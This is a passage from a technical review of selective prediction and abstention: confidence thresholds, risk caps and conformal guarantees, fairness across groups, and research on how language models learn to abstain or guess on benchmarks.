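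For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. The paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds. In the 1,000-case example with accurate confidences, answering everything scores 825 − 3 × 175 = 300 points, answering only when confidence is above 0.75 scores 460, and answering only the top group scores 400. The policies rank in the same order as before. Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT use penalties of this kind.

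*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) rescales the rule to give 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. At t = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The paper adds that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model estimates its chance of being right accurately. A model that puts its chance at 90% when it is really 60% will answer and, on average, lose points.

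Developers can also use such penalties as a training reward. A fixed penalty of λ for each error corresponds to a threshold of λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 1 teaches the model to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each penalty gives only one trade-off between accuracy and coverage. A hospital that later wanted a stricter model would have to retrain it, whereas a threshold on a separate confidence score can be changed at any time.

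### When some errors cost more than others

The simple form of Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, use a more general version that calculates the expected loss of each possible answer and picks the answer with the lowest, or abstains if even that is higher than the loss from abstaining.

Suppose the penalty is 5 for a missed pneumonia, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for an abstention. Let q be the probability that the patient has pneumonia. Answering "pneumonia" has an expected penalty of 1 − q, which is below 0.5 when q is above 50%. Answering "no pneumonia" has an expected penalty of 5q, which is below 0.5 when q is below 10%. The model should abstain when q is between 10% and 50%.

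A single confidence threshold can't reproduce this policy. A model should answer when it is 60% sure of pneumonia but abstain when it is 85% sure of no pneumonia. With a threshold of 75%, it would do the opposite in both cases. On 1,000 patients who each have a 15% chance of pneumonia, it would answer "no pneumonia" every time and miss 150 cases, for a total penalty of 750. Abstaining on all of them would have brought a penalty of 500.

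The remedy is a separate cut-off for each answer. Charoenphakdee and colleagues train classifiers to decide directly which side of each cut-off a case falls on, without estimating q. But the penalties are built into the training, so changing them means retraining. All these methods also require someone to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed pneumonia.

### The risk–coverage curve

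The penalties for wrong answers and for abstaining are often hard to set. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of a self-driving car, where a designer would have to put a number on how bad it is to disengage the autopilot. Franc and colleagues add that errors and abstentions may be measured in different units. A designer who can't set the penalties can instead compare the results of every possible threshold and choose one.

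The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. In the 1,000-case example, selective risk is 5% at 50% coverage, 10.6% at 80% and 17.5% at 100%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, measured such curves on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They compared a threshold on an ordinary network's highest class probability with SelectiveNet, a single network that learns both how to classify and when to abstain for a chosen coverage.

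| Coverage | Error with a threshold on class probability | Error with SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% |

Withholding answers on the tenth of the images the ordinary network was least sure about removed about 60% of its errors. Each further tenth removed fewer errors because fewer were left. Training for abstention also helped, but much less than abstaining itself.

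The choice of score can matter more. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* reports about 10% error at 60% coverage when the score is the highest class probability. When the score came from repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off, the error at the same coverage was above 20%.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, and a smaller area is better. Franc and colleagues show that this area equals the expected selective risk when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. In the 1,000-case example the area is about 0.078. A score that ranked the cases at random would give 0.175, and a perfect one that put all 175 errors last would give 0.016.

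The area under the risk-coverage curve has two weaknesses as a basis for choosing a system. It depends on the model's accuracy as well as on how well its confidence score ranks its answers, so an accurate model with a poor confidence score can beat a less accurate model with a good one. It also gives equal weight to coverages that nobody would use. A clinic that needs answers on 90% of its cases gains nothing from low risk at 20% coverage.

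Some language models learn to write "I don't know" and have no adjustable score, so a plot of error rate against the share of questions answered shows one point for each model instead of a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares such a model with a thresholded one by moving the threshold until both answer the same share of questions, then comparing their error rates.

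### A cap on risk or a floor on coverage

There are two common ways to pick a point on the curve without setting a penalty for abstaining. With a cap on risk, the model answers as many cases as possible while keeping its error rate within a limit. With a floor on coverage, it answers at least a given share of cases with as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that both lead to the same kind of policy as a fixed penalty. The model answers cases whose expected error is below some cut-off and abstains on those above it. If necessary, it chooses at random whether to answer cases exactly at the cut-off.

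The cap limits the average error rate across all answers, so the model can answer individual cases with a higher chance of error than the cap. Suppose the designer of the 1,000-case system allows an error rate of 10%. Answering only when confidence is at least 90% gives 500 answers and 25 errors, an error rate of 5%. The designer can therefore lower the cut-off to add 250 cases from the middle group, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. These bring 50 more errors, for a total of 75 errors in 750 answers, exactly 10%.

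Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, tested a method for loosening a safe threshold while capping the error rate at 20%. They used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of everyday knowledge. The method raised the share of questions one model answered from 67% to 78%. The extra answers were wrong 23% of the time, although the error rate for all answers was only 7.8%. The cap gives little protection to a user who receives one of the extra answers, which is a reason to show the confidence score as well.

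A minimum coverage is easier to meet because it can be checked without labels, but the threshold has to be set on data the model wasn't trained on. When Geifman and El-Yaniv set a threshold on CIFAR-10's training images to answer 75% of cases, the network answered only 64% of the test images. To avoid this shortfall, developers can score a separate set of unlabelled cases and set the threshold at the 25th percentile of those scores. With n such cases, coverage will be within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the target with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, that is 4.3 percentage points.

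### A threshold with a guarantee

Capping risk requires labelled data. The simplest method, used in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), is to pick the loosest threshold that keeps the observed error rate on a held-out labelled set within the cap. However, that observed rate may be low by chance.

Suppose the model answers 300 held-out cases at some threshold and gets 9 wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but the true rate could be higher. To find out how much higher, let k be the number of errors and n the number of answers, and solve this equation for b:

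Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ

The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. With k = 9, n = 300 and δ = 0.05, b is about 5.2%. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain nine errors or fewer only 5% of the time. The designer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 5.2%. This upper limit, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, would satisfy a cap of 6% but not one of 5%.

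The calculation assumes that the designer picked the threshold before looking at the data. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best makes it more likely that one passes by luck. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds tried. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* uses a binary search, which halves the range of candidates at each step, so it tries only about log₂ m thresholds for m held-out cases. With 600 held-out cases it tries 10, and each must pass at δ = 0.005. The bound for 9 errors in 300 answers then rises from 5.2% to 6.5%, so the threshold no longer meets the 6% cap.

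With enough data, the method sets thresholds only slightly stricter than necessary. On CIFAR-10, with about 5,000 held-out images and δ = 0.001, it met a 1% cap on the error rate while answering 79% of the test images, and a 5% cap while answering 96%. The measured error rates were 0.92% and 4.86%. On ImageNet, it answered almost 60% of the images and guaranteed that the true label would be among the model's five best guesses in 98% of those cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Its method computes an upper bound on the error rate at each threshold and keeps the loosest threshold whose bound meets the target.

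### How conformal methods relate

Conformal prediction also offers guarantees from held-out data, but it outputs a set of labels instead of one label or none. The set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, whatever the underlying model. For a yes-or-no question, a doubtful case produces the set {yes, no}, which must contain the right answer but doesn't indicate which one it is. *Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses abstention for this reason when predicting whether clinical trials will succeed.

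Conformal risk control extends the approach to other kinds of loss. As *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) explains, it limits the expected loss instead of the chance that the set misses the true label. The standard version assumes that a stricter setting never increases the loss, but the error rate among answered cases can rise when the threshold does. In the ten-patient pneumonia example, a threshold of 70% gives one error in seven answers, or 14%. Raising the threshold to 85% removes two right answers and no wrong ones, so the error rate rises to one in five, or 20%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without the assumption, the standard procedure can miss its target by an arbitrary amount.

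Later work has found that the excess over the target error rate is usually limited. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that if the threshold comes from a fixed grid, the excess shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n held-out cases. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the excess grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds tried. Wang, Ye and colleagues constructed a case with 25 held-out examples and a 20% target in which picking the loosest threshold that looked acceptable gave a true error rate of 20.8%.

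The kind of guarantee matters more in practice than an excess of that size. Conformal risk control typically limits the error rate averaged over all the held-out samples a designer might have drawn. With a cap of 10%, one hospital could have an error rate of 12% and another 8%, and the average would still be within the cap. The binomial method limits the chance that a given hospital exceeds the cap, which is more useful to a hospital that calibrates its system once.

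In tests by Wang, Ye and colleagues, the averaged guarantee did not lead to more answers either. Their method starts from a threshold certified as safe on a separate sample and loosens it by a limited number of cases. It answered fewer questions in 51 of 60 comparisons than Learn-then-Test, an older approach that, like the binomial method, treats each threshold as a hypothesis to be tested.

Any certificate sharply reduces the share of questions a model answers when the model is only slightly better than the cap requires. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a small model with an uncertified threshold answered 35% of the questions and had an error rate of 19.9%, just within the 20% cap. With the certified threshold from Wang, Ye and colleagues' method, the same model answered 0.4%.

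### Too few labels

A model that makes no errors on a small test set may still have a high error rate. If it makes no errors in n answers, the upper bound on its error rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Confirming that the error rate is within a 10% cap therefore takes at least 29 answers without an error, a 5% cap takes 59, and a 1% cap takes 299. Only cases the model answers count, so a model that answers half of them needs about twice as many labeled cases.

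In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with a cap of 10%. They wanted a threshold for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and had plenty of labels from MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark. The table shows the share of ARC questions the model could answer when the threshold was set with labels from ARC alone and when it was set with labels from both benchmarks.

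| Labelled ARC questions | Answered, ARC labels only | Answered, both sets of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 33% |
| 50 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 56% | 36% |
| 250 | 68% | 39% |
| 500 | 70% | 42% |

Old labels helped when there were almost no new ones, but hurt once there were 100 or more. Using them also voids the guarantee, which assumes that the held-out cases resemble the new ones. Here the old questions were harder, which made the threshold too strict, whereas easier ones would have made it too loose.

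Wrong labels can have a similar effect to missing ones. When Salem and colleagues randomly flipped 10% of the labels for another small model, Qwen3-4B, the share of questions it answered fell from 85% to 8.5%, because some right answers counted as errors. Random mistakes like these make a system too cautious. Mistakes that the labeller shares with the model are more dangerous, because the labeller then marks wrong answers as right.

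### When new cases differ from the held-out ones

Salem and colleagues also set a threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. Qwen3-4B's error rate exceeded the 10% cap in 47% of 500 trials, compared with 11% when the mixture stayed the same. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate exceeded the cap in 32% of trials, compared with 9%.

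Both models already exceeded the intended 5% before the mixture changed. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small number of held-out questions, about 590. Two other factors could have contributed. The method picked the loosest of 100 thresholds without correcting for the search, and the error rate on a finite test set will sometimes exceed 10% even when the true rate is lower.

The difficulty levels came from the model's own confidence score, which might have made failure more likely. But when Salem and colleagues used another model's score to define difficulty, the cap still failed in 31% to 39% of trials across three models.

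Changing the prompt can do more harm than changing the questions. Salem and colleagues set a threshold using Qwen3-4B's default prompt and got an error rate of 7.3%. When they kept the threshold but switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate rose to 20.3%, twice the cap. Switching to formal wording raised it only to 7.8%, and a developer could not have told from the two prompts which one was safe to use with the same threshold.

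Resetting the threshold with labels from the reasoning prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%. Recalibration is the most dependable remedy, but it must be repeated after every change to the model, the prompt or the population. Someone has to notice the change and label new cases, and until then the threshold's guarantee no longer applies.

Setting a separate threshold for each kind of case protects against changes in the mix of cases, since a threshold for hard questions stays valid however many of them arrive. In the tests where half the questions were hard, separate thresholds kept Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B within the cap in at least 98% of trials. They helped Gemma-3-4B less. Its confidence scores ranked its answers poorly, and it exceeded the cap in 7% or 11% of trials, depending on how difficulty was defined.

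To guarantee the cap for every group at once, Salem and colleagues divided δ among the groups and, when a group's threshold rejected a case, tried a broader group's threshold. No trial exceeded the cap for Qwen3-4B, but coverage fell from 85% to 48%. Dividing δ accounted for about 11 of the 37 percentage points lost. The rest came mainly from setting the broader thresholds on the harder questions that the narrower thresholds had rejected. Only 1.8% of the answers given were wrong under a 10% cap, so the system was withholding many right answers. On MMLU-Pro, the models answered almost nothing because they were too weak on its harder questions to answer more within a 10% cap.

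### Groups that gain less, or lose

A threshold can lower the average error rate while raising the rate for some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examined this on five datasets where models tend to rely on a misleading shortcut. One task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients may still need a diagnosis.

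Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models answered fewer cases. The group with the lowest accuracy did much worse:

- On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as coverage fell.
- On the chest X-rays and two other datasets, it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.
- On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% when coverage was halved, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

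Whether a threshold improves accuracy depends on how confidence is distributed among right and wrong answers. Jones and colleagues define an answer's margin as the model's confidence in it, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. A threshold removes the answers with margins near zero, leaving the confident right answers and the confident wrong ones. If a group's margins follow a symmetric bell curve, a stricter threshold raises accuracy when most of the group's answers are right, because confident right answers outnumber confident wrong ones, but leaves a higher share of errors when most are wrong.

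Suppose two groups have bell curves of the same width, and the model abstains whenever the margin is within one standard deviation of zero:

| Group | Accuracy with no threshold | Share answered | Accuracy among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 62% | 98% |
| B | 40% | 33% | 32% |

If group B makes up a tenth of the patients, overall accuracy rises from 85% to 94%, and a developer who looks only at the average will consider this a clear success. No single threshold on this score would help group B, because the model is most confident in the cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

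The problem also affects models that predict quantities. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, predicted patients' annual medical expenses and withheld the predictions with the highest estimated uncertainty. As they withheld more predictions, the error on the rest shrank for women, who were the majority in the data, and grew for men. A model fits its uncertainty estimates mostly to the larger group, and different features may make a case hard to predict in a smaller group.

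Shah and colleagues propose a criterion called monotonic selective risk, which requires that no group's error rise when coverage falls. They prove that a model meets this criterion if it uses features that predict the same average and spread of outcomes in every group. In a simulated example, dropping a feature that made uncertainty misleading for the minority let both groups benefit from abstention but slightly raised overall error.

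Jones and colleagues instead trained the classifier to minimise the error of the worst-off group rather than the average error. The groups then had similar accuracy before any abstention, and the worst group's accuracy rose consistently as the model abstained more often, although small gaps remained on the chest X-rays and one other dataset. Both remedies require group labels during training. A hospital that never recorded which X-rays showed a chest tube could neither apply them nor measure the disparity.

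## How language models abstain and why they often answer anyway

A chatbot usually abstains by writing "I don't know" as ordinary text, without a separate program checking its confidence score against a threshold. Its training and prompt determine how readily it abstains.

### How a model comes to write "I don't know"

The easiest way to make a model abstain is to instruct it to. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, gave the reasoning model Qwen3-8B a two-sentence instruction to answer if it had enough information and abstain if it did not. On questions with a missing premise, such as what a phone call costs when the rate for the first minutes isn't given, correct abstentions rose from 47.8% to 78.7%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 92.1% to 90.0%. The effect lasts only while the instruction is in the prompt.

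Fine-tuning a model on examples of abstention makes the behaviour permanent. The developer collects questions that the model should not answer and pairs each with a suitable response, such as "I don't know" or a correction of a false premise. The examples have to match what that model knows. It learns to abstain too often if it is trained to say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered, and it learns to guess if it is trained on correct answers to questions it could not have answered.

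Rewards avoid this labelling problem, because the model attempts each question during training and its errors reveal what it does not know. A large penalty for errors teaches the model to answer only when it is very likely to be right, which can lose many right answers. If the penalty for an error is nine times the reward for a right answer, the threshold is 90%. Given 100 questions that it has an 85% chance of getting right, the model would abstain on all of them, losing about 85 right answers to avoid about 15 wrong ones. As with low stated confidence, a model that never abstains needs some examples of abstention before rewards can work.

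A separate program can also monitor the model's reasoning and stop it. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that counts phrases such as "impossible to determine" in the text a model writes before its answer. To set a limit, the developer runs the model on well-posed problems and records the peak density of such phrases in each piece of reasoning. With 99 problems and a tolerance of 5%, the limit is the 95th smallest peak. On a new question, the program checks the density every 250 tokens and halts the model if it exceeds the limit. The system can then abstain or ask for the missing information. If new well-posed questions resemble the 99, the program wrongly halts at most 5% of them on average. This guarantee limits over-abstention, whereas the usual guarantees for selective prediction limit errors.

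### A default that familiar names switch off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the internal mechanism behind abstention in Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features promotes a "can't answer" response. This group is active by default when a user asks a question, but features that respond to familiar names suppress it.

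When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppressed the model's default of abstaining, and the model answered basketball. With the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, the default stayed on and the model abstained. They then artificially switched on the familiar-name features while asking about Batkin, and the model answered chess.

The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one he did not write. Recognising his name was enough to turn off the default of abstaining. This evidence comes from a few prompts on one older model, so other models may work differently.

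### Whether low confidence causes abstention

A model could also abstain because it has learnt that certain topics or wordings usually call for "I don't know", however confident it is in its answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in four phases in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using multiple-choice questions made from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Most of the detailed results are for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

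In the first phase, GPT-4o had to choose one of four answers to each of 1,000 questions, and the researchers recorded the recalibrated probability of its choice as its confidence. In the second phase, it saw the same questions but could also abstain. Confidence from the first phase predicted abstention better than the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or the availability of relevant documents. Its standardised effect was 0.99, about ten times that of any alternative. At about 77% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain, and ten more points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

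In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues changed the model's activations directly, using Gemma 3 27B because researchers can access its activations. They averaged the activations on 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

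The table shows what abstention cost in right answers, as percentages of all questions.

| Condition | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no option to abstain | 63.7 | 36.3 | 0 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o, option to abstain | 30.0 | 13.4 | 56.6 | 69.1 |
| Gemma, steered to high confidence | 49.9 | 43.1 | 7.0 | 53.7 |
| Gemma, steered to low confidence | 19.8 | 13.7 | 66.5 | 59.2 |

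Every question had a correct option, so abstaining on any question GPT-4o could answer was over-abstention. Per 1,000 questions, the option to abstain removed 229 wrong answers and 337 right ones. This was partly because the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, but GPT-4o also used its confidence poorly. On a separate set of questions, the same confidence score had an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an external threshold on a score with that AUROC would give about 94% accuracy, compared with 69% from GPT-4o's own abstentions, while answering as many questions as GPT-4o did.

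The steering result shows that a direction inside the model controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that this direction represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues sorted questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the fifth option, which was to abstain, so their vector may partly encode a preference for that option. Their mediation analysis attributes 67% of the effect to shifted confidence and 26% to a changed decision rule. It has a similar problem because it measures shifted confidence as the change in the same gap, and Gemma abstains when the fifth option has the highest probability. The confidence recorded in the first phase, before the model could abstain, is a cleaner measure, but it shows only a correlation with abstention.

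In the fourth phase, the researchers told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. Higher thresholds produced more abstention, and the threshold and the model's own confidence had about equal effects (1.03 and 1.09). But GPT-4o did not apply the threshold literally. When it was 80% confident and the threshold was only 46%, it still abstained half the time. Gemma, given the wording that worked for GPT-4o, abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find a prompt it followed. Asking a model to answer only if it is 90% sure will probably change how often it abstains, but the model may not apply a 90% threshold.

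Each model's stated confidence also helped to predict whether it would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. They measured this confidence by showing the model its own answer and asking how confident it was. Stated confidence was worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, so some abstentions followed the less accurate of the two scores.

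### Questions that have no answer

All of Kumaran and colleagues' questions had answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes many unanswerable questions among its more than 35,000, which come from 20 datasets. Some ask about the future, and some rest on a false premise, such as the question of whether winged leopards fly faster than birds. Others are subjective, concern events after the model's training, or leave out necessary information. For three of the datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems.

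The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A clarifying question, a caveat or a correction of the premise also counts as abstaining. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so differences of a few points between models are not very informative.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
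|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, its reasoning version | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, its reasoning version | 80% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 80% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |

Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 405B abstained about as often as the 8B version, despite having fifty times as many parameters. Reasoning training mattered much more. The two reasoning models with a direct non-reasoning counterpart gained 3 and 5 points of accuracy but lost 20 and 28 points of abstention recall. Recall also fell on mathematics and science, the subjects the training was meant to improve. The models often wrote in their reasoning that information was missing, then made up a value and gave a definite answer. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its recall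 stayed the same or fell.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for checkable answers teach models to commit to an answer, but their results suggest that this is only part of the cause. They studied Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers lowered average recall by 2 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and by 1 point in the 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's recall on questions with missing context had fallen by more than this at an earlier stage, when it was trained on example answers. They think the examples may have included few questions of that kind, which would have given the model little chance to learn how to handle them.

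A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, helped both ordinary and reasoning models abstain. The instruction was to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient and to question users who made wrong assumptions or left their intent unclear. Recall rose without a significant loss of precision, the share of abstentions that are justified. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that a prompt can make up for poor reasoning about uncertainty.

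### How to measure over-abstention

A model that never answers would have perfect recall, so Kirichenko and colleagues also report precision, which was close to 1 for most models on most datasets. They conclude that models rarely abstain when they should answer.

A model can have high abstention precision on a test but still abstain mostly on answerable questions in use, because precision depends on the proportion of questions that are unanswerable. Suppose a model abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions and 6% of answerable ones. On a test with 100 of each, 60 of its 66 abstentions are right, a precision of 91%. If only 50 of 1,000 real questions are unanswerable, the model abstains correctly on 30 and wrongly on 57. Its precision falls to 34%, although its behaviour has not changed. The false-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains, is 6% in both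 cases, so it describes the model better.

The false-abstention rate doesn't measure whether a model has become less accurate on the answerable questions it does answer, which can happen if, for instance, it starts to reject correct reasoning. Comparing accuracy on all answerable questions before and after a change captures both this loss and the loss from false abstentions.

### Training on a single question

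Newer training methods recover much of the abstention that reasoning models lack. In November 2026, Li and Gu reported that training on one unanswerable question was enough to do this in two Qwen3 models. The question asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call but gives the rate only for time after the sixteenth minute. The training data includes neither an answer nor a label marking the question as unanswerable.

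The method copies the effect of an instruction into the model. A frozen copy of the model receives the two-sentence instruction to abstain if the question is unanswerable, and the model in training does not. The trained model writes 32 responses to the payphone question at each step. At every token t, the system compares the two models' probabilities for the next token, p_t for the trained model and q_t for the frozen copy, and training reduces the average difference:

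Loss = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) · ln(p_t(v) / q_t(v))

The inner sum runs over all possible tokens v and is zero when the two models agree. Because T is the length of the response, long, circular reasoning does not dominate. Training takes ten steps.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on 744 test questions about mathematics, history and science.

| Method | Right on answerable questions | Correct abstention on unanswerable ones | False abstention |
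|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| Training on 1,120 questions | 90.0% | 76.7% | 0.9% |
| Training on one question | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |

Training on one question produced the most correct abstentions and lost the most right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the users. If a lost right answer is as bad as a made-up one, this training is better than no training when more than about 8% of questions are unanswerable, and better than the simple instruction only when more than about 22% are. More than half of the test questions were unanswerable, a much higher share than most services are likely to see.

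The choice of question also matters. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate in the payphone question, training on it brought no improvement. They propose ranking candidate questions by the initial difference between the two models, and the two lowest-ranked questions they tried were almost useless. But the payphone question ranked 541st of 599 and worked better than the top two, so they would not have found it by ranking. On the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, the method produced fewer correct abstentions than the instruction did (64.1% against 69.6%).

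The success of such a small intervention suggests that these models could already detect missing premises and mainly needed to act on what they detected. Before training, Qwen3-4B still answered in more than two-fifths of the cases where its reasoning explicitly identified the missing premise. The test questions lacked information that the user should have supplied, so the results don't show whether the method also helps when the model lacks a fact.

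### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains separately how two stages of training lead models to make false statements about facts they don't know. During pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the statistics of its training text. No pattern connects a person's name with a birthday, so a model that has not memorised the date cannot tell the true one from the other 364. The paper proves that, roughly, a model's rate of false statements is at least twice the error rate it would have at sorting statements into valid and invalid. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result applies to models that match the statistics of the text, not to a model that always writes "I don't know" and therefore makes no errors.

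Later training could teach the model to abstain, but the paper argues that the usual tests discourage it. If two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, one that abstains on the other 40 scores 60. One that guesses and gets 4 of them right scores 64, but gives 36 false answers. Developers compete on such scores, so they have a reason to prefer the model that guesses. Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one, WildBench, gave partial credit. The paper argues that more tests for hallucination would not remove the incentive as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing, so it proposes changing how those benchmarks score errors and abstentions.

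AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scores answers in this way. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the original version asks 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and tells models that abstaining is better than being wrong. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and abstentions and partly right answers earn nothing. The total, as a percentage of all questions, is the net score. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

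Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out right answers, so a hallucination rate of 50% means that the model answered wrongly on half of the questions it didn't get right, not that half of its answers were wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The table compares it with three models from the 2025 launch. The numbers of wrong answers and Fable 5.2's hallucination rate are calculated from the published figures, and the hallucination rate is approximate because of rounding.

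| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |

The best net score rose from 5 to 67 in a year, even though version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy. Most of the improvement came from greater knowledge. Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus did, but when it doesn't get a question right, it is at least as likely as Claude 4.1 Opus to give a wrong answer rather than abstain. Other recent models abstain much more reliably. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%.

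A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third at 8%, and Artificial Analysis listed the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B first, at 1%, on an earlier version of the benchmark. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this net score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. It would be far from the top today.

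These results raise some objections to the argument about grading. Models that faced the same public tests in 2025 had hallucination rates from 26% to 81%, so developers' choices must matter a great deal. The single-question training changed Qwen3's behaviour without changing how benchmarks score answers, which suggests that part of the problem is a lack of suitable training examples. Any penalty also reflects a judgement about how bad errors are. AA-Omniscience adds as much for a right answer as it subtracts for a wrong one, so it rewards answering whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A model tuned for it would guess too often for use in a hospital.

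The incentive to guess has also begun to change. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, reports that version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' general intelligence index for models gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest. Attempting one more would raise its expected index score only if its chance of being right were above about 56%, whereas any chance above zero would be enough if only accuracy counted.

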